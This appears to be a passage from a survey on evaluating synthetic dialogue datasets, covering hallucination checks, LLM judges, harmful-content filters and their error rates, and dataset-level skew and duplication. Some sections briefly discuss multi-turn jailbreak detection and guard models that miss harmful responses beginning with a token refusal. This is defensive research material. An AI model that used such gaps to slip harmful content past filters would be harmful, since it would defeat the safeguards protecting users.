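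When a model answers wrongly, its sampled answers often all agree. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on seven datasets, mostly of questions and answers, including several on finance. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that a model answered wrongly. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.62, so on some datasets it was no better than guessing.

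Pawar and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. This helped in many of the unanimous cases, because the model often gave individual tokens lower probabilities when it was wrong. But between 21% and 56% of the unanimous errors, again depending on the dataset, had higher token probabilities than the median sound answer.

Comparing samples is also harder with invented dialogues, because disagreement between them is often harmless. If the generator gives a character a dog in one sample and a cat in another, neither is an error. A dataset maker could avoid some of these differences by keeping the earlier turns the same and resampling only one reply. But if the earlier turns contain a mistake, every new reply builds on it and may repeat it.

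### DiaSynth's check on its own dialogues

*DiaSynth* (Suresh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily a consistency score can be mistaken for an error rate. DiaSynth takes a list of topics, divides each into subtopics, invents personas for each subtopic and generates conversations between the personas. The researchers used four models and two sets of example dialogues to make eight datasets, each with 1,035 to 1,410 dialogues.

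To look for hallucinations, the researchers compared each dialogue with a summary of it, using a version of SelfCheckGPT based on BERTScore. The average scores for the eight datasets ranged from 0.716 to 0.793, and the paper concludes that hallucination levels are "at worst around 25%, which is acceptable". It does not explain how the scores lead to that percentage. The researchers most likely subtracted the scores from 1, which gives 21% to 28%. They evidently took a higher score to mean fewer hallucinations, since they describe Phi-3, which had some of the highest scores, as the most robust model.

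BERTScore measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning, so neither 25% nor 28% is a share of false statements. "The clinic shuts at weekends" and "We're closed on Saturday and Sunday" would score below 1 although they agree. "The clinic is open on Saturday" and "The clinic is closed on Saturday" would score high although they conflict. A summary also leaves things out and uses different words, which lowers the score even when both texts are accurate. Converting such a score into an error rate requires a set of dialogues that people have labelled.

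The comparison also had no independent source of facts, because the same model wrote each dialogue and then summarized it. If a doctor in the dialogue says that antibiotics cure flu, a good summary will repeat the claim and the two texts will agree. The comparison also departs from SelfCheckGPT's basic idea of comparing separate answers to the same prompt.

Suresh and colleagues used a second method, ChainPoll, which repeatedly asks a model to reason step by step about whether a text contains hallucinations. Lower scores are better, and the eight datasets scored between 0.120 and 0.237. These scores are not necessarily the share of false statements either. If the score is the proportion of "yes" answers, an average of 0.2 could mean that the model answered "yes" every time for a fifth of the dialogues and never for the rest, or that it answered "yes" a fifth of the time for each dialogue.

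The two methods ranked the models differently. Among the four datasets that used examples from DialogSum, a collection of dialogues with summaries, LLaMA-3's had the best BERTScore result, 0.793, and the worst ChainPoll result, 0.205. The differences are small, but the conflicting rankings suggest that the two scores measure different things. Few people would accept a dataset in which a quarter of the statements were false for training a model to answer health questions, and DiaSynth's results don't establish whether its share of false statements is above or below a quarter.

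### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the dialogue, any source material and a written definition of the fault to look for. It returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation and a confidence level. Unlike an NLI model, it can follow detailed instructions, such as a rule to ignore small talk. The labelling study described earlier showed how much the judge's verdicts depend on the definition in the prompt.

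Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model, with five "decision models", which choose between fixed labels and give a probability for each. The test contained 9,852 items from six existing datasets. None of these was a dataset of generated dialogues, so the results are only a guide to how the judges would perform on one. For 2,675 responses that should have matched a given source, the results for three of the judges were:

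| Judge | Hallucinations missed | Sound responses flagged | Total cost | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 | 2.0 seconds |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 | 0.3 seconds |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 | 0.3 seconds |

All three checkers had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%, but would produce very different datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on hallucinated and on sound responses. Suppose 500 of 10,000 responses contain a hallucination. At these error rates, gpt-6-sol would catch about 470 and wrongly flag about 2,740 sound responses, while pplx would catch about 340 and wrongly flag about 300. A dataset maker might prefer gpt-6-sol if they have plenty of spare dialogues and pplx if they have few.

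At each judge's cost per test item, judging every turn of SODA once would cost about $45,000 with gpt-6-sol and about $370 with pplx. The test items included source documents, so SODA's short social dialogues would probably cost less to judge.

Judges were less accurate at detecting contradictions within a single text, with balanced accuracy of 77.1% for gpt-6-sol and 69.0% for jev. In one of the two datasets, jev missed 49% of the contradictions inserted into news articles, stories and encyclopaedia entries. This suggests that a judge would also miss many conflicts between distant turns in a conversation, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

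A judge model's confidence is an unreliable guide to which verdicts people should review. Of the verdicts gpt-6-sol got wrong, 69% had a reported confidence of at least 90%. If people reviewed only the verdicts below 90% confidence, they would miss most of its errors.

Accuracy varies widely even among recent models. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compares 14 models. On one set of English examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 71.3% of the time, but both scored about 72% on a set about the behaviour of AI agents. Checks can be much less accurate with weak models. Cherif tested six detection methods on answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). Three of the methods, including an LLM judge, gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones.

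### Looking for outside evidence

A check that searches the web can find errors in claims that the given sources don't cover. A widely used method, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), splits a response into self-contained claims. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the short snippets that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim. The snippets may omit relevant details that are in a table or deep in the text of a page. SAFE can then reject a true claim, or accept a false one because an ambiguous phrase seems to support it.

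Fan and colleagues built a judge that reads the sources themselves. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims from the answers, each with the reference that the answer cites for it.
2. Another model searches for evidence and decides after each search whether it has enough, up to a limit of five searches. It typically selects up to two web pages and one PDF per search.
3. The software divides the full texts into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.
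4. A judge model decides whether the reference is correct and whether its content supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. If the evidence does not settle the matter, a model that can search the web for itself takes over.

Checking whether a cited source supports a claim catches errors that checking only whether the source exists would miss. In one of the paper's examples, a model describes SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference is real, but SimpleQA was designed to use questions whose answers should not change over time.

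To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed on 92.5% of the decisions about content. The judge agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, and SAFE agreed with it 81.8% of the time. The difference is only about seven claims, so it is weak evidence that the new judge is better. Search fees for ten answers came to about 11 cents, in addition to the cost of the judge model. At that rate, the search fees alone could exceed $100,000 for a dataset with millions of turns.

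The HalluHard benchmark appeared in February 2026 and has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation is a generated dialogue with three answers. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without web search. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and web search came second, at 38.2%.

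The questions were deliberately difficult, and a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, so these rates do not mean that 30% of what Claude Opus 4.5 wrote was false. The average also combines two kinds of score. The programming score is the share of answers with at least one fault, while the other three are shares of claims. On research questions, 7.0% of this configuration's claims had a faulty reference, but 29.5% had content that the source did not support. A dataset maker who checks only that cited documents exist would miss most of these failures.

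The 30.2% figure also describes models from late 2025. Without web search, GPT-5.2 had an average hallucination rate of 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, so newer models may well have lower rates on the same questions. Liu and colleagues tested a later model, gpt-6-sol, but they measured how well it detects hallucinations, not how often it produces them.

Web evidence is less useful for checking dialogues that contain invented details. A search cannot confirm the opening hours of an invented clinic or the symptoms of an invented patient, and a judge may treat the lack of results as evidence of a hallucination. Fan and colleagues had a similar problem with computer code. A search for a function that the model had defined earlier in its own answer might find nothing, so they had the judge read whole answers for code. Makers of fictional dialogue datasets would need to separate claims about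 the real world, such as how long a certificate lasts, from details that exist only in the story.

### When the generator and the judge make the same mistakes

A judge model may accept a false statement because it has learned the same falsehood as the generator. If both models learned from old web pages that a yellow fever certificate lasts ten years, one could write the claim and the other approve it. The risk is most obvious when a single model does both jobs, as GPT-3.5 did for SODA, but different models can also share training data, or one may have learned from the other's output.

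Indirect evidence suggests that generation and detection depend on the same knowledge. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* found that models that hallucinate less when writing also tend to be better at locating the false parts of a text. If both abilities depend on the same knowledge, a generator will often be a poor judge of the subjects it gets wrong. But the finding is a correlation across models, so it does not show how often a given model approves its own errors, or whether it approves them more often than it approves another model's. A direct test would have several models judge their own and each other's dialogues, and use human labels to identify the errors each one missed.

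Self-checking can still be useful, because a model can apparently detect some of its errors after writing them. In Cherif's comparison, self-evaluation, in which a model assesses its own answer, had the highest overall AUC of the six methods, though it was only 0.688.

The usual response is to use a different judge, or several. How much this helps depends on how much the judges' errors overlap. If two judges each miss 20% of hallucinations, 4% will get past both if their misses are independent, and 20% will if they miss the same ones.

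Liu and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. Their method had the strongest decision model judge most cases and passed the ones it was least sure of to another model. This improved balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on false facts, invented facts and conflicts with a source. It brought no gain on contradictions within a text and only 0.7 points on failures to follow instructions. A simple majority vote among three models did worse than the best single model on three of the five types of fault, because two weaker judges could outvote a stronger one. The study measured how much the judges' errors overlap with each other, but not how much they overlap with a generator's errors.

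Retrieved evidence addresses the problem more directly because the verdict then depends partly on text that neither model wrote. A current page from a health authority can correct an outdated error that the generator and judge share. The judge model can still make mistakes when extracting the claim, writing the query or interpreting the results. The search can also return outdated sources, such as an old leaflet that gives the ten-year limit for yellow fever certificates, which would appear to confirm the mistake.

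## How filters for harmful content score a dialogue

A filter for harmful content checks a dialogue against a policy that states what the dataset may not contain. The policy can be a short list of banned words or several pages of rules.

In an invented example, Carl tells an assistant that his ex-wife has moved away and won't give him her address. He asks which primary schools are near her office, then what time they finish, then where parents usually wait. The assistant answers each question politely. Neither speaker uses an offensive word, and a parent new to the area might ask any of the three questions. But the answers together help Carl find someone who appears to be avoiding him.

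The main types of filter read different amounts of such a dialogue:

| Filter | Text it reads | What it returns | Typical rule for discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Individual words and phrases | Any matches | One match, or more than a set number |
| Toxicity score | One comment or turn | A score from 0 to 1 | A score of at least 0.5 or 0.7 |
| Guard model | A message, often with the turns before it | A label and harm category, or a score for each category | An "unsafe" label, or any score of at least 0.5 |
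| LLM judge | The dialogue and a written policy | A verdict, sometimes with reasons | A verdict that the dialogue breaks the policy |

### Word lists

A word list is fast, and anyone can see which word caused a removal. It would not flag Carl's dialogue, but it might discard a harmless one about a photographer's next "shoot". More advanced filters can also flag harmless text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that a guard model wrongly flagged "coke" meaning the drink and the phrase "kill the lights".

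Some dataset makers now use a language model to filter harmful content. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) adapted SODA's method to generate 48,001 everyday dialogues in German, Spanish, French and Italian, then used a large language model to filter out profanity. A model can recognise insults missing from a word list, but its decisions are harder to predict than those of a word list.

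### Toxicity scores

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was for years the usual tool for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The service returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as threats and insults.

Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and the company stopped handling access requests in February. Dataset makers will need another filter from 2027, and nobody will be able to rerun the scores published for older datasets. Reruns were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that rescored a well-known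 set of test prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

Perspective scores each text separately, using only the first 501 characters, or roughly 80 words. If a dataset maker submitted a whole dialogue as one text, the score would cover only the opening.

Researchers often use thresholds of 0.5 or 0.7, but a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the text is toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in that dataset really were toxic. In a dataset where only 1% of comments are toxic, the odds for a comment with the same score would be

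(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.024

which is a probability of about 2.3%. This assumes that toxic comments look alike in both datasets, and so do harmless ones.

The obvious replacements for Perspective share some of its weaknesses. Detoxify is an open model, so users can keep a fixed version, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 categories, but OpenAI can change the model without changing its name. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear versions for new projects. They also want researchers who archive Perspective scores to record the date, the threshold and, where possible, the version.

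### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to apply a list of harm categories. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard that reads the dialogue and classifies the latest message as safe, controversial or unsafe. The guard also outputs a harm category, such as violence or self-harm, and whether the assistant refused the user's request. Users set the threshold by choosing strict mode, which treats controversial messages as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats them as safe.

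The better mode depends on the test. Guard developers usually report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, its F1 was 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. Annotators labelled the two benchmarks under different policies, so F1 partly measures how well a filter's policy matches the benchmark's.

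Other guards return a score for each category. Iris Content Guard, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, reads a user's request or an assistant's response along with the earlier turns. It returns 14 scores and by default flags anything that scores at least 0.5 in any category. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares it with seven other open models, setting each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. Iris caught 93.2% of harmful responses and 78.6% of harmful requests. The next best models caught 65.7% and 66.1%, respectively.

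This comparison favours Iris, because the benchmark was Reflection's own and Iris was trained on Reflection's policy. The team also tested Iris on public benchmarks, after removing items whose labels conflicted with that policy. There, Iris had a slightly lower average F1 than the best general-purpose model but used much less computation. Iris is intended only for English.

Errors in the benchmarks make all such scores less certain. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent mistakes by a version of their guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some counted in both groups. Because they were assessing their own model, they had a reason to blame the benchmarks.

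### Harmful requests and safe replies

Many safety datasets contain dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. A filter has to read the reply to tell these from dialogues in which the assistant helps.

Lenin and colleagues tested a guard trained on ordinary data with 332 pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, one response turned harmful partway through while the other stayed safe. The guard judged both responses correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful response, it typically did so about 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

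The guard model had evidently learned to judge the prompt rather than the response. In its training data, 97.8% of harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so it had little training in detecting responses that turn harmful partway through. The researchers trained a copy of the model on new pairs of safe and harmful responses, then averaged the parameters of the two models. False positives fell by 38% on six English benchmarks, but the merged model still missed 30.1% of the harmful responses in one of them, WildGuardTest.

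A guard that checks only the prompt would discard good refusals. A guard that relies on signs of refusal can let harmful responses through, since a response can begin "I can't help with that" and then give instructions anyway. An earlier version of HaloGuard could miss a harmful response that opened with a single sentence of refusal.

Makers of small safety datasets can review every example themselves instead of relying on a guard model. Baiamonte and colleagues kept or wrote harmful prompts in five languages, had a model generate safe replies, and reviewed all 5,414 pairs by hand.

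### Judges with a written policy

An LLM judge can apply a policy that it has never seen before. Shieldstral, a small model from Mistral AI, combines features of a guard and a judge. As *Shieldstral* (2026) explains, the model receives a text and a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?" Its score is

s = e^(z_yes) ÷ (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the raw scores the model gives to the answers "yes" and "no". If they are equal, s is 0.5. If "yes" is higher by 2, s is 0.88.

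*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) shows how such scores can become a decision under a longer policy. The researchers gave Shieldstral the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and had it answer ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm. They treated a post as safe if all ten scores were below 0.5, and otherwise gave it the label with the highest score.

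Thresholds are harder to adjust with general-purpose models that reason before they answer. In Ovalle and colleagues' test on user requests, the written verdicts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an F1 of 88.5%, close to Iris's 88.8%. But with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of the harmful ones, while Iris caught 78.6%. The probabilities such models give their verdicts tend to cluster near 0 or 1, and no threshold can separate a safe request from a harmful one if both score 0.99.

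A filter can also set a threshold by running the judge several times and counting the verdicts. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a review of real conversations with a mental-health chatbot in which a judge assessed each conversation four times. At first, clinicians reviewed any conversation that at least one run had flagged. This produced more false alarms than they could handle, so the team raised the threshold to three runs out of four. That reduced the workload, but clinicians no longer saw conversations that only one or two runs had flagged.

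### Single turns and whole dialogues

A filter that reads only one speaker can miss a lot of harm. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent comments from the forums 4chan and Reddit to two early chatbots and scored both the comments and the replies with Perspective. Depending on the chatbot and forum, between 38% and 62% of the toxic replies followed a comment that was not toxic, so a filter that checked only the user's side would have missed them.

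Harm can also build up over a conversation. *UNIWIZ* (Das and Srihari, 2024) gives an example of a chatbot that argues against a user's harmful plans but gradually comes to endorse them. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three open models usually gave safe responses on the first turn, but the share of safe responses fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. Checking only the opening turns would therefore be misleading.

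A filter that scores every turn needs a rule for combining the scores. Das and Srihari generated 17,638 dialogues in which a user keeps defending a harmful idea and the assistant keeps arguing against it. A classifier scored the quality of each counter-argument from 0 to 1. The paper gives two versions of the rule for keeping a dialogue. In one, every counter-argument must score above 0.8, and in the other, the overall score must. If the overall score is an average, a dialogue with nine counter-arguments at 0.95 and one at 0.10 fails the first version but passes the second, with an average of 0.865. The classifier was right only about 70% of the time on its own test data.

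Discarding a dialogue whenever any turn is flagged avoids this problem but multiplies false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags a share p of acceptable turns, and its errors are independent, the share of acceptable dialogues with n turns that it wrongly flags is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter wrongly flags 1% of turns and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one turn in about 9.6% of ten-turn dialogues and 16% of 17-turn dialogues, which is roughly the average length in UniWiz. To keep the rate for ten-turn dialogues at 2%, the filter could wrongly flag only 0.2% of turns. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A dialogue about a sensitive subject may trigger several false alarms while most others trigger none, which would lower the overall rate but concentrate the losses on sensitive subjects.

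A filter that reads the whole dialogue could recognise the pattern in Carl's questions. Llama Guard 3 normally scores individual messages, but *TRACE* (2026) gives it the full conversation and instructs it to consider where the user's requests are leading. Hu, Salih and colleagues built a classifier that summarises each turn and then looks for patterns across turns (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, 2026). On 14,038 conversations, its F1 was 93.9%, about 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, and its false-positive rate was half Claude's.

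More context can also make a detector worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector that measures how training on a text would change a model's parameters and compares that change with the pattern for unsafe text. When the harmless conversations in the test were realistic, the detector worked best on single turns without the earlier ones. These studies all concern jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get around a model's safety training, so the results may not apply to generated conversations between fictional characters.

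### Dialogues in other languages

A guard that works well in English may do much worse in another language. The table shows F1 scores for classifying responses in PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark of about 29,000 exchanges in 17 languages, many of them translated from English. The first three rows come from *OpenGuardrails* (2025) and the last from Lenin and colleagues.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Average of 17 languages |
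|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 74.5% | 44.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4% | 46.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict mode | 79.3% | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly | 87.1% | 82.7% | 83.1% |

HaloGuard 2.0-Poly had the best average but did much worse in Hindi than in English. It missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi and 4.6% in English, and wrongly flagged 12.8% of safe responses in Hindi and 4.7% in English. Its results may also be too favourable, because Lenin and colleagues used its failures on this benchmark to design some of its training data.

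The definition of harm also affects a filter's results. On prompts, *SingGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 84% for the largest Qwen3Guard model in loose mode on PolyGuardPrompts, but only 52% on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts. *PGuard* (2026) reports 87.7% for the same model on RTP-LX prompts. One possible reason for the gap is that loose mode treats controversial messages as safe. HaloGuard 2.0's policy explicitly allows rude responses that don't help anyone cause harm. That may suit a filter for AI assistants, but it could let through a generated dialogue in which one schoolchild bullies another.

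### How many flagged dialogues are harmful

When harm is rare, even an accurate filter can flag more harmless dialogues than harmful ones. If 1% of a million generated dialogues are harmful, a filter that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 9,000 harmful dialogues and 19,800 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
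| Kept | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |

Of the flagged dialogues, 31% are harmful, and 1,000 harmful ones remain in the release. If just 0.1% of the dialogues were harmful before filtering, the same filter would flag 20,880, and 4.3% of those would be harmful.

If Iris performed as well on these dialogues as it did on responses in Ovalle and colleagues' tests, it would catch 93.2% of the harmful dialogues and wrongly flag 5% of the others. The release would contain 680 harmful dialogues instead of 1,000, but its makers would discard 49,500 acceptable ones instead of 19,800.

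At SODA's cost of about two cents per dialogue, generating 19,800 replacements for discarded dialogues would cost about $400. The bigger problem is that the false positives may not be a random sample, so the filter may remove some kinds of dialogue much more often than others.

### What filters wrongly remove

Hartmann and colleagues review studies of which groups' language Perspective wrongly flags. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" received a high toxicity score. Later researchers found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. It also labelled some replies opposing hate speech as hateful. But it scored an abusive Hindi word at only 0.10, compared with 0.97 for the same insult in English.

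Such a filter could remove many harmless dialogues with gay characters from a dataset while leaving in abuse written in Hindi. Hartmann and colleagues argue that filtering with Perspective also makes models trained on the filtered data worse at understanding the affected communities and at writing in their language.

Filters can also remove dialogues about abuse or suicide, even when they show someone responding well. Removing every conversation that Canary marked as needing intervention may have been reasonable for SODA's everyday chat, but it could have removed one in which someone persuades a suicidal friend to get help.

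People also disagree about some of these cases. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, two raters assessed 94 items and gave the same rating on the criterion about crisis resources for 80 of them (85%), so a filter cannot match both raters on the other 14. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59.

### Changing the policy or the threshold

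Defenders of automatic filters can argue that many of these mistakes come from the wrong policy or threshold. *Shieldstral* argues that the same text can be appropriate in a tool for cybersecurity researchers and deeply harmful on a mental-health platform. A team making a suicide-prevention dataset could write a policy that allows people to talk about suicidal thoughts but forbids encouragement and instructions. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% on a test of adapting to different policies. The test used harm categories designed separately from those used in training, but language models wrote the test examples, so real cases may be harder.

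Ovalle and colleagues recommend choosing the score threshold on a labelled sample of the data to be filtered, because false-positive rates can differ from those on a benchmark. If the filter scores each category separately, a team can also set a high threshold for self-harm and a low one for hate speech.

This flexibility helps most when the filter already ranks harmful text above acceptable text. Separate thresholds for Hindi and English might correct a consistent difference in scores between the two languages. But if a filter scores "I am a gay man" higher than a real insult in the same language, any threshold that catches the insult will also remove the harmless sentence. Written policies also give a lot of power to whoever writes the prompt, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that people track prompt versions no more carefully than model versions.

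### Datasets that contain harm on purpose

Some datasets need to include harmful dialogues, for example to train a filter to recognise them. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 1,572 risky conversations between young people and AI systems, covering harms such as grooming, manipulation and emotional dependence. Anyone who builds such a dataset needs to check that each label is right and decide who should have access.

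The researchers collected real chats from 15 people aged 13 to 21 and built a list of 91 specific risks. They used GPT-4o to create scenarios for each risk and DeepSeek R1 to write the conversations, because DeepSeek R1 refused less often. The conversations averaged six turns, and the team divided them into 8,802 snippets, each usually a message and its reply. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 then voted on whether each snippet showed the intended risk.

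Three researchers checked 1,720 snippets, and the models' majority vote agreed well with theirs (Cohen's kappa of 0.82). The team removed a conversation only if none of its snippets showed the risk, which left 8,450 snippets. Of these, 1,749 are labeled "safe", since a harmful conversation can contain harmless exchanges. The final set covers 78 of the 91 risks. Some of the other 13 cannot appear in dialogue, such as those about a company's privacy policy. The models refused to write about the rest, which included some of the most serious forms of abuse.

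Yu and colleagues combined these snippets with the real chats and tested several filters on 2,921 of them, 63% of which were risky. They also trained their own filter, YouthSafe, on other snippets from the collection. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Filter | Risky snippets caught | Safe snippets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 4.6% | 0.7% |
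| Perspective API | 23.0% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3, own categories | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, youth categories | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Aegis, own categories | 44.7% | 12% |
| Aegis, youth categories | 66.3% | 23% |
| YouthSafe | 88.7% | 21% |

The existing filters missed most of the risky snippets when they used their own categories. Giving Aegis a list of risks to young people helped it catch many more, but it also flagged almost twice as many safe snippets. The same change made almost no difference to Llama Guard 3, so a filter that accepts a new policy may not apply it well. Qwen3Guard and Iris are newer than these filters and might do better.

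YouthSafe caught far more risky snippets, but at this threshold it would be a poor filter for an ordinary dataset. Its precision of 88% depends on the high proportion of risky snippets in the test. If only 1% of snippets were risky, only about 4% of the snippets it flagged would be risky. Some of its false alarms came from role-play, including an exchange in which a fictional killer talks about earlier victims. The filters also saw each snippet without the earlier conversation, so the test does not measure how well they detect grooming or manipulation that develops over many turns.

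## Harms that show only in the dataset as a whole

A dataset can cause harm even if every dialogue in it passes every filter. Some problems come from how often something occurs across thousands of dialogues, and others appear only when someone trains a model on the data.

### Skewed counts

A dataset of 10,000 generated medical dialogues might include 800 about chest pain, in each of which the doctor either orders heart tests or puts the pain down to anxiety.

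| Patient | Heart tests | Anxiety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Women | 120 | 280 | 400 |

In a dataset of 10,000 dialogues, men with chest pain get heart tests 75% of the time and women 30%. In 280 of the dialogues, a woman is told that anxiety is causing her chest pain. A reader might find nothing wrong with any one of these, because anxiety can cause chest pain, but a model trained on the dataset could learn to take women's chest pain less seriously. A reviewer who read 100 dialogues at random would see about eight on chest pain, too few to notice the pattern.

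Dataset makers can find such a skew by counting how often each group is given each job, illness or temper. Those who generate dialogues from structured records, as Stolte and Fetzer did, can count the fields directly. Others can have a language model label each speaker, although labelling errors that differ between groups could create or hide a skew. Some counts will also look unusual by chance. With 10 groups and 50 attributes, about 25 of the 500 counts would look unusual at the 5% significance level even if the generator had assigned every attribute at random.

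An unequal count may reflect real differences, because illnesses and jobs are not evenly spread. The makers have to decide whether they want equal shares or real-world rates. Correcting a skew by deletion wastes data. To raise the women's rate of heart tests to 75%, the team would have to discard 240 of the 280 anxiety dialogues. It is easier to choose each diagnosis independently of the patient's sex before generating anything, as Doan and colleagues did with occupations and regions.

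### Repetition

Generators also produce repeated dialogues. These carry extra weight in training, and if copies appear in both the training and the test data, they inflate the test scores.

An exact-match search misses two consultations that differ only in names and wording. To find these near-duplicates, dataset makers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness between vectors a and b is

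cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The makers keep only one of any pair that scores above a threshold. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, removed near-paraphrases from their generated prompts with similarity scores of this kind. As with harm scores, they need to choose the threshold on their own data, for example by reading some pairs at several score levels. A million dialogues form about 500 billion pairs, so large datasets need search software that compares each dialogue only with its likely neighbours.

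Removing close pairs does not help if all the dialogues are moderately alike. Stolte and Fetzer measured this wider sameness by embedding every sentence and averaging the results, so that each conversation became one point. They then calculated how the points spread out:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one independent direction. If three directions have variances of 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is about 1.5, and with 4, 3 and 3 it is about 2.9. Their dialogues had a ratio of 23.3 when the prompts varied personas, settings and the order of topics, compared with 9.2 without these variations. An extraction model trained on the varied dialogues filled in 64.8% of record fields correctly, against 57.5% for one trained on the plainer kind. The ratio also depends on sample size, text length and language, so it is safest for comparing versions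 of the same dataset.

Averaging sentences discards their order, so it misses how a conversation develops. *Beyond Mode Collapse* trained a classifier to tell real emotional-support conversations from generated ones, using features that keep some of this information, such as when a supporter first makes a suggestion. Higher scores mean that two sets of conversations are easier to tell apart. Two sets of real conversations scored 3.2 when compared with each other. Compared with real conversations, those that GPT-5.6 Terra wrote from prompts alone scored 95.6, and those from the paper's own method, which plans the sequence of moves first, scored 58.1.

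### Counselling that follows a schedule

*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) looked more closely at how such conversations unfold by comparing ten counselling datasets in English and Mandarin. The reference was ESConv, a set of 1,300 chats between people in distress and trained peer supporters. Two datasets were partly real: AnnoMI contains acted demonstrations of counselling, and PsyDial combines real counsellors' turns with generated patients. The other seven were synthetic, including three with 2,050 dialogues that the researchers generated themselves.

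GPT-5.6 Luna gave each turn one of 38 emotion labels, which the researchers converted into distress scores. They also sorted the counsellors' turns into eight strategies, such as questions, suggestions and affirmation. The table shows ESConv and five of the synthetic datasets. The last two are the researchers' own.

| Dataset | Patient ends positive | Patient's mood never changes | Most common strategy |
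|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (human) | 67.3% | 0.8% | Questions, 23.8% |
| SimPsyDial | 84.2% | 1.5% | Suggestions, 49.0% |
| PsyChain | 88.2% | 0.3% | Suggestions, 47.4% |
| PsychEval | 48.0% | 0.0% | Questions, 47.4% |
| Dual Agent | 19.5% | 43.7% | Affirmation, 47.5% |
| Zero-shot | 60.8% | 0.4% | Affirmation, 50.1% |

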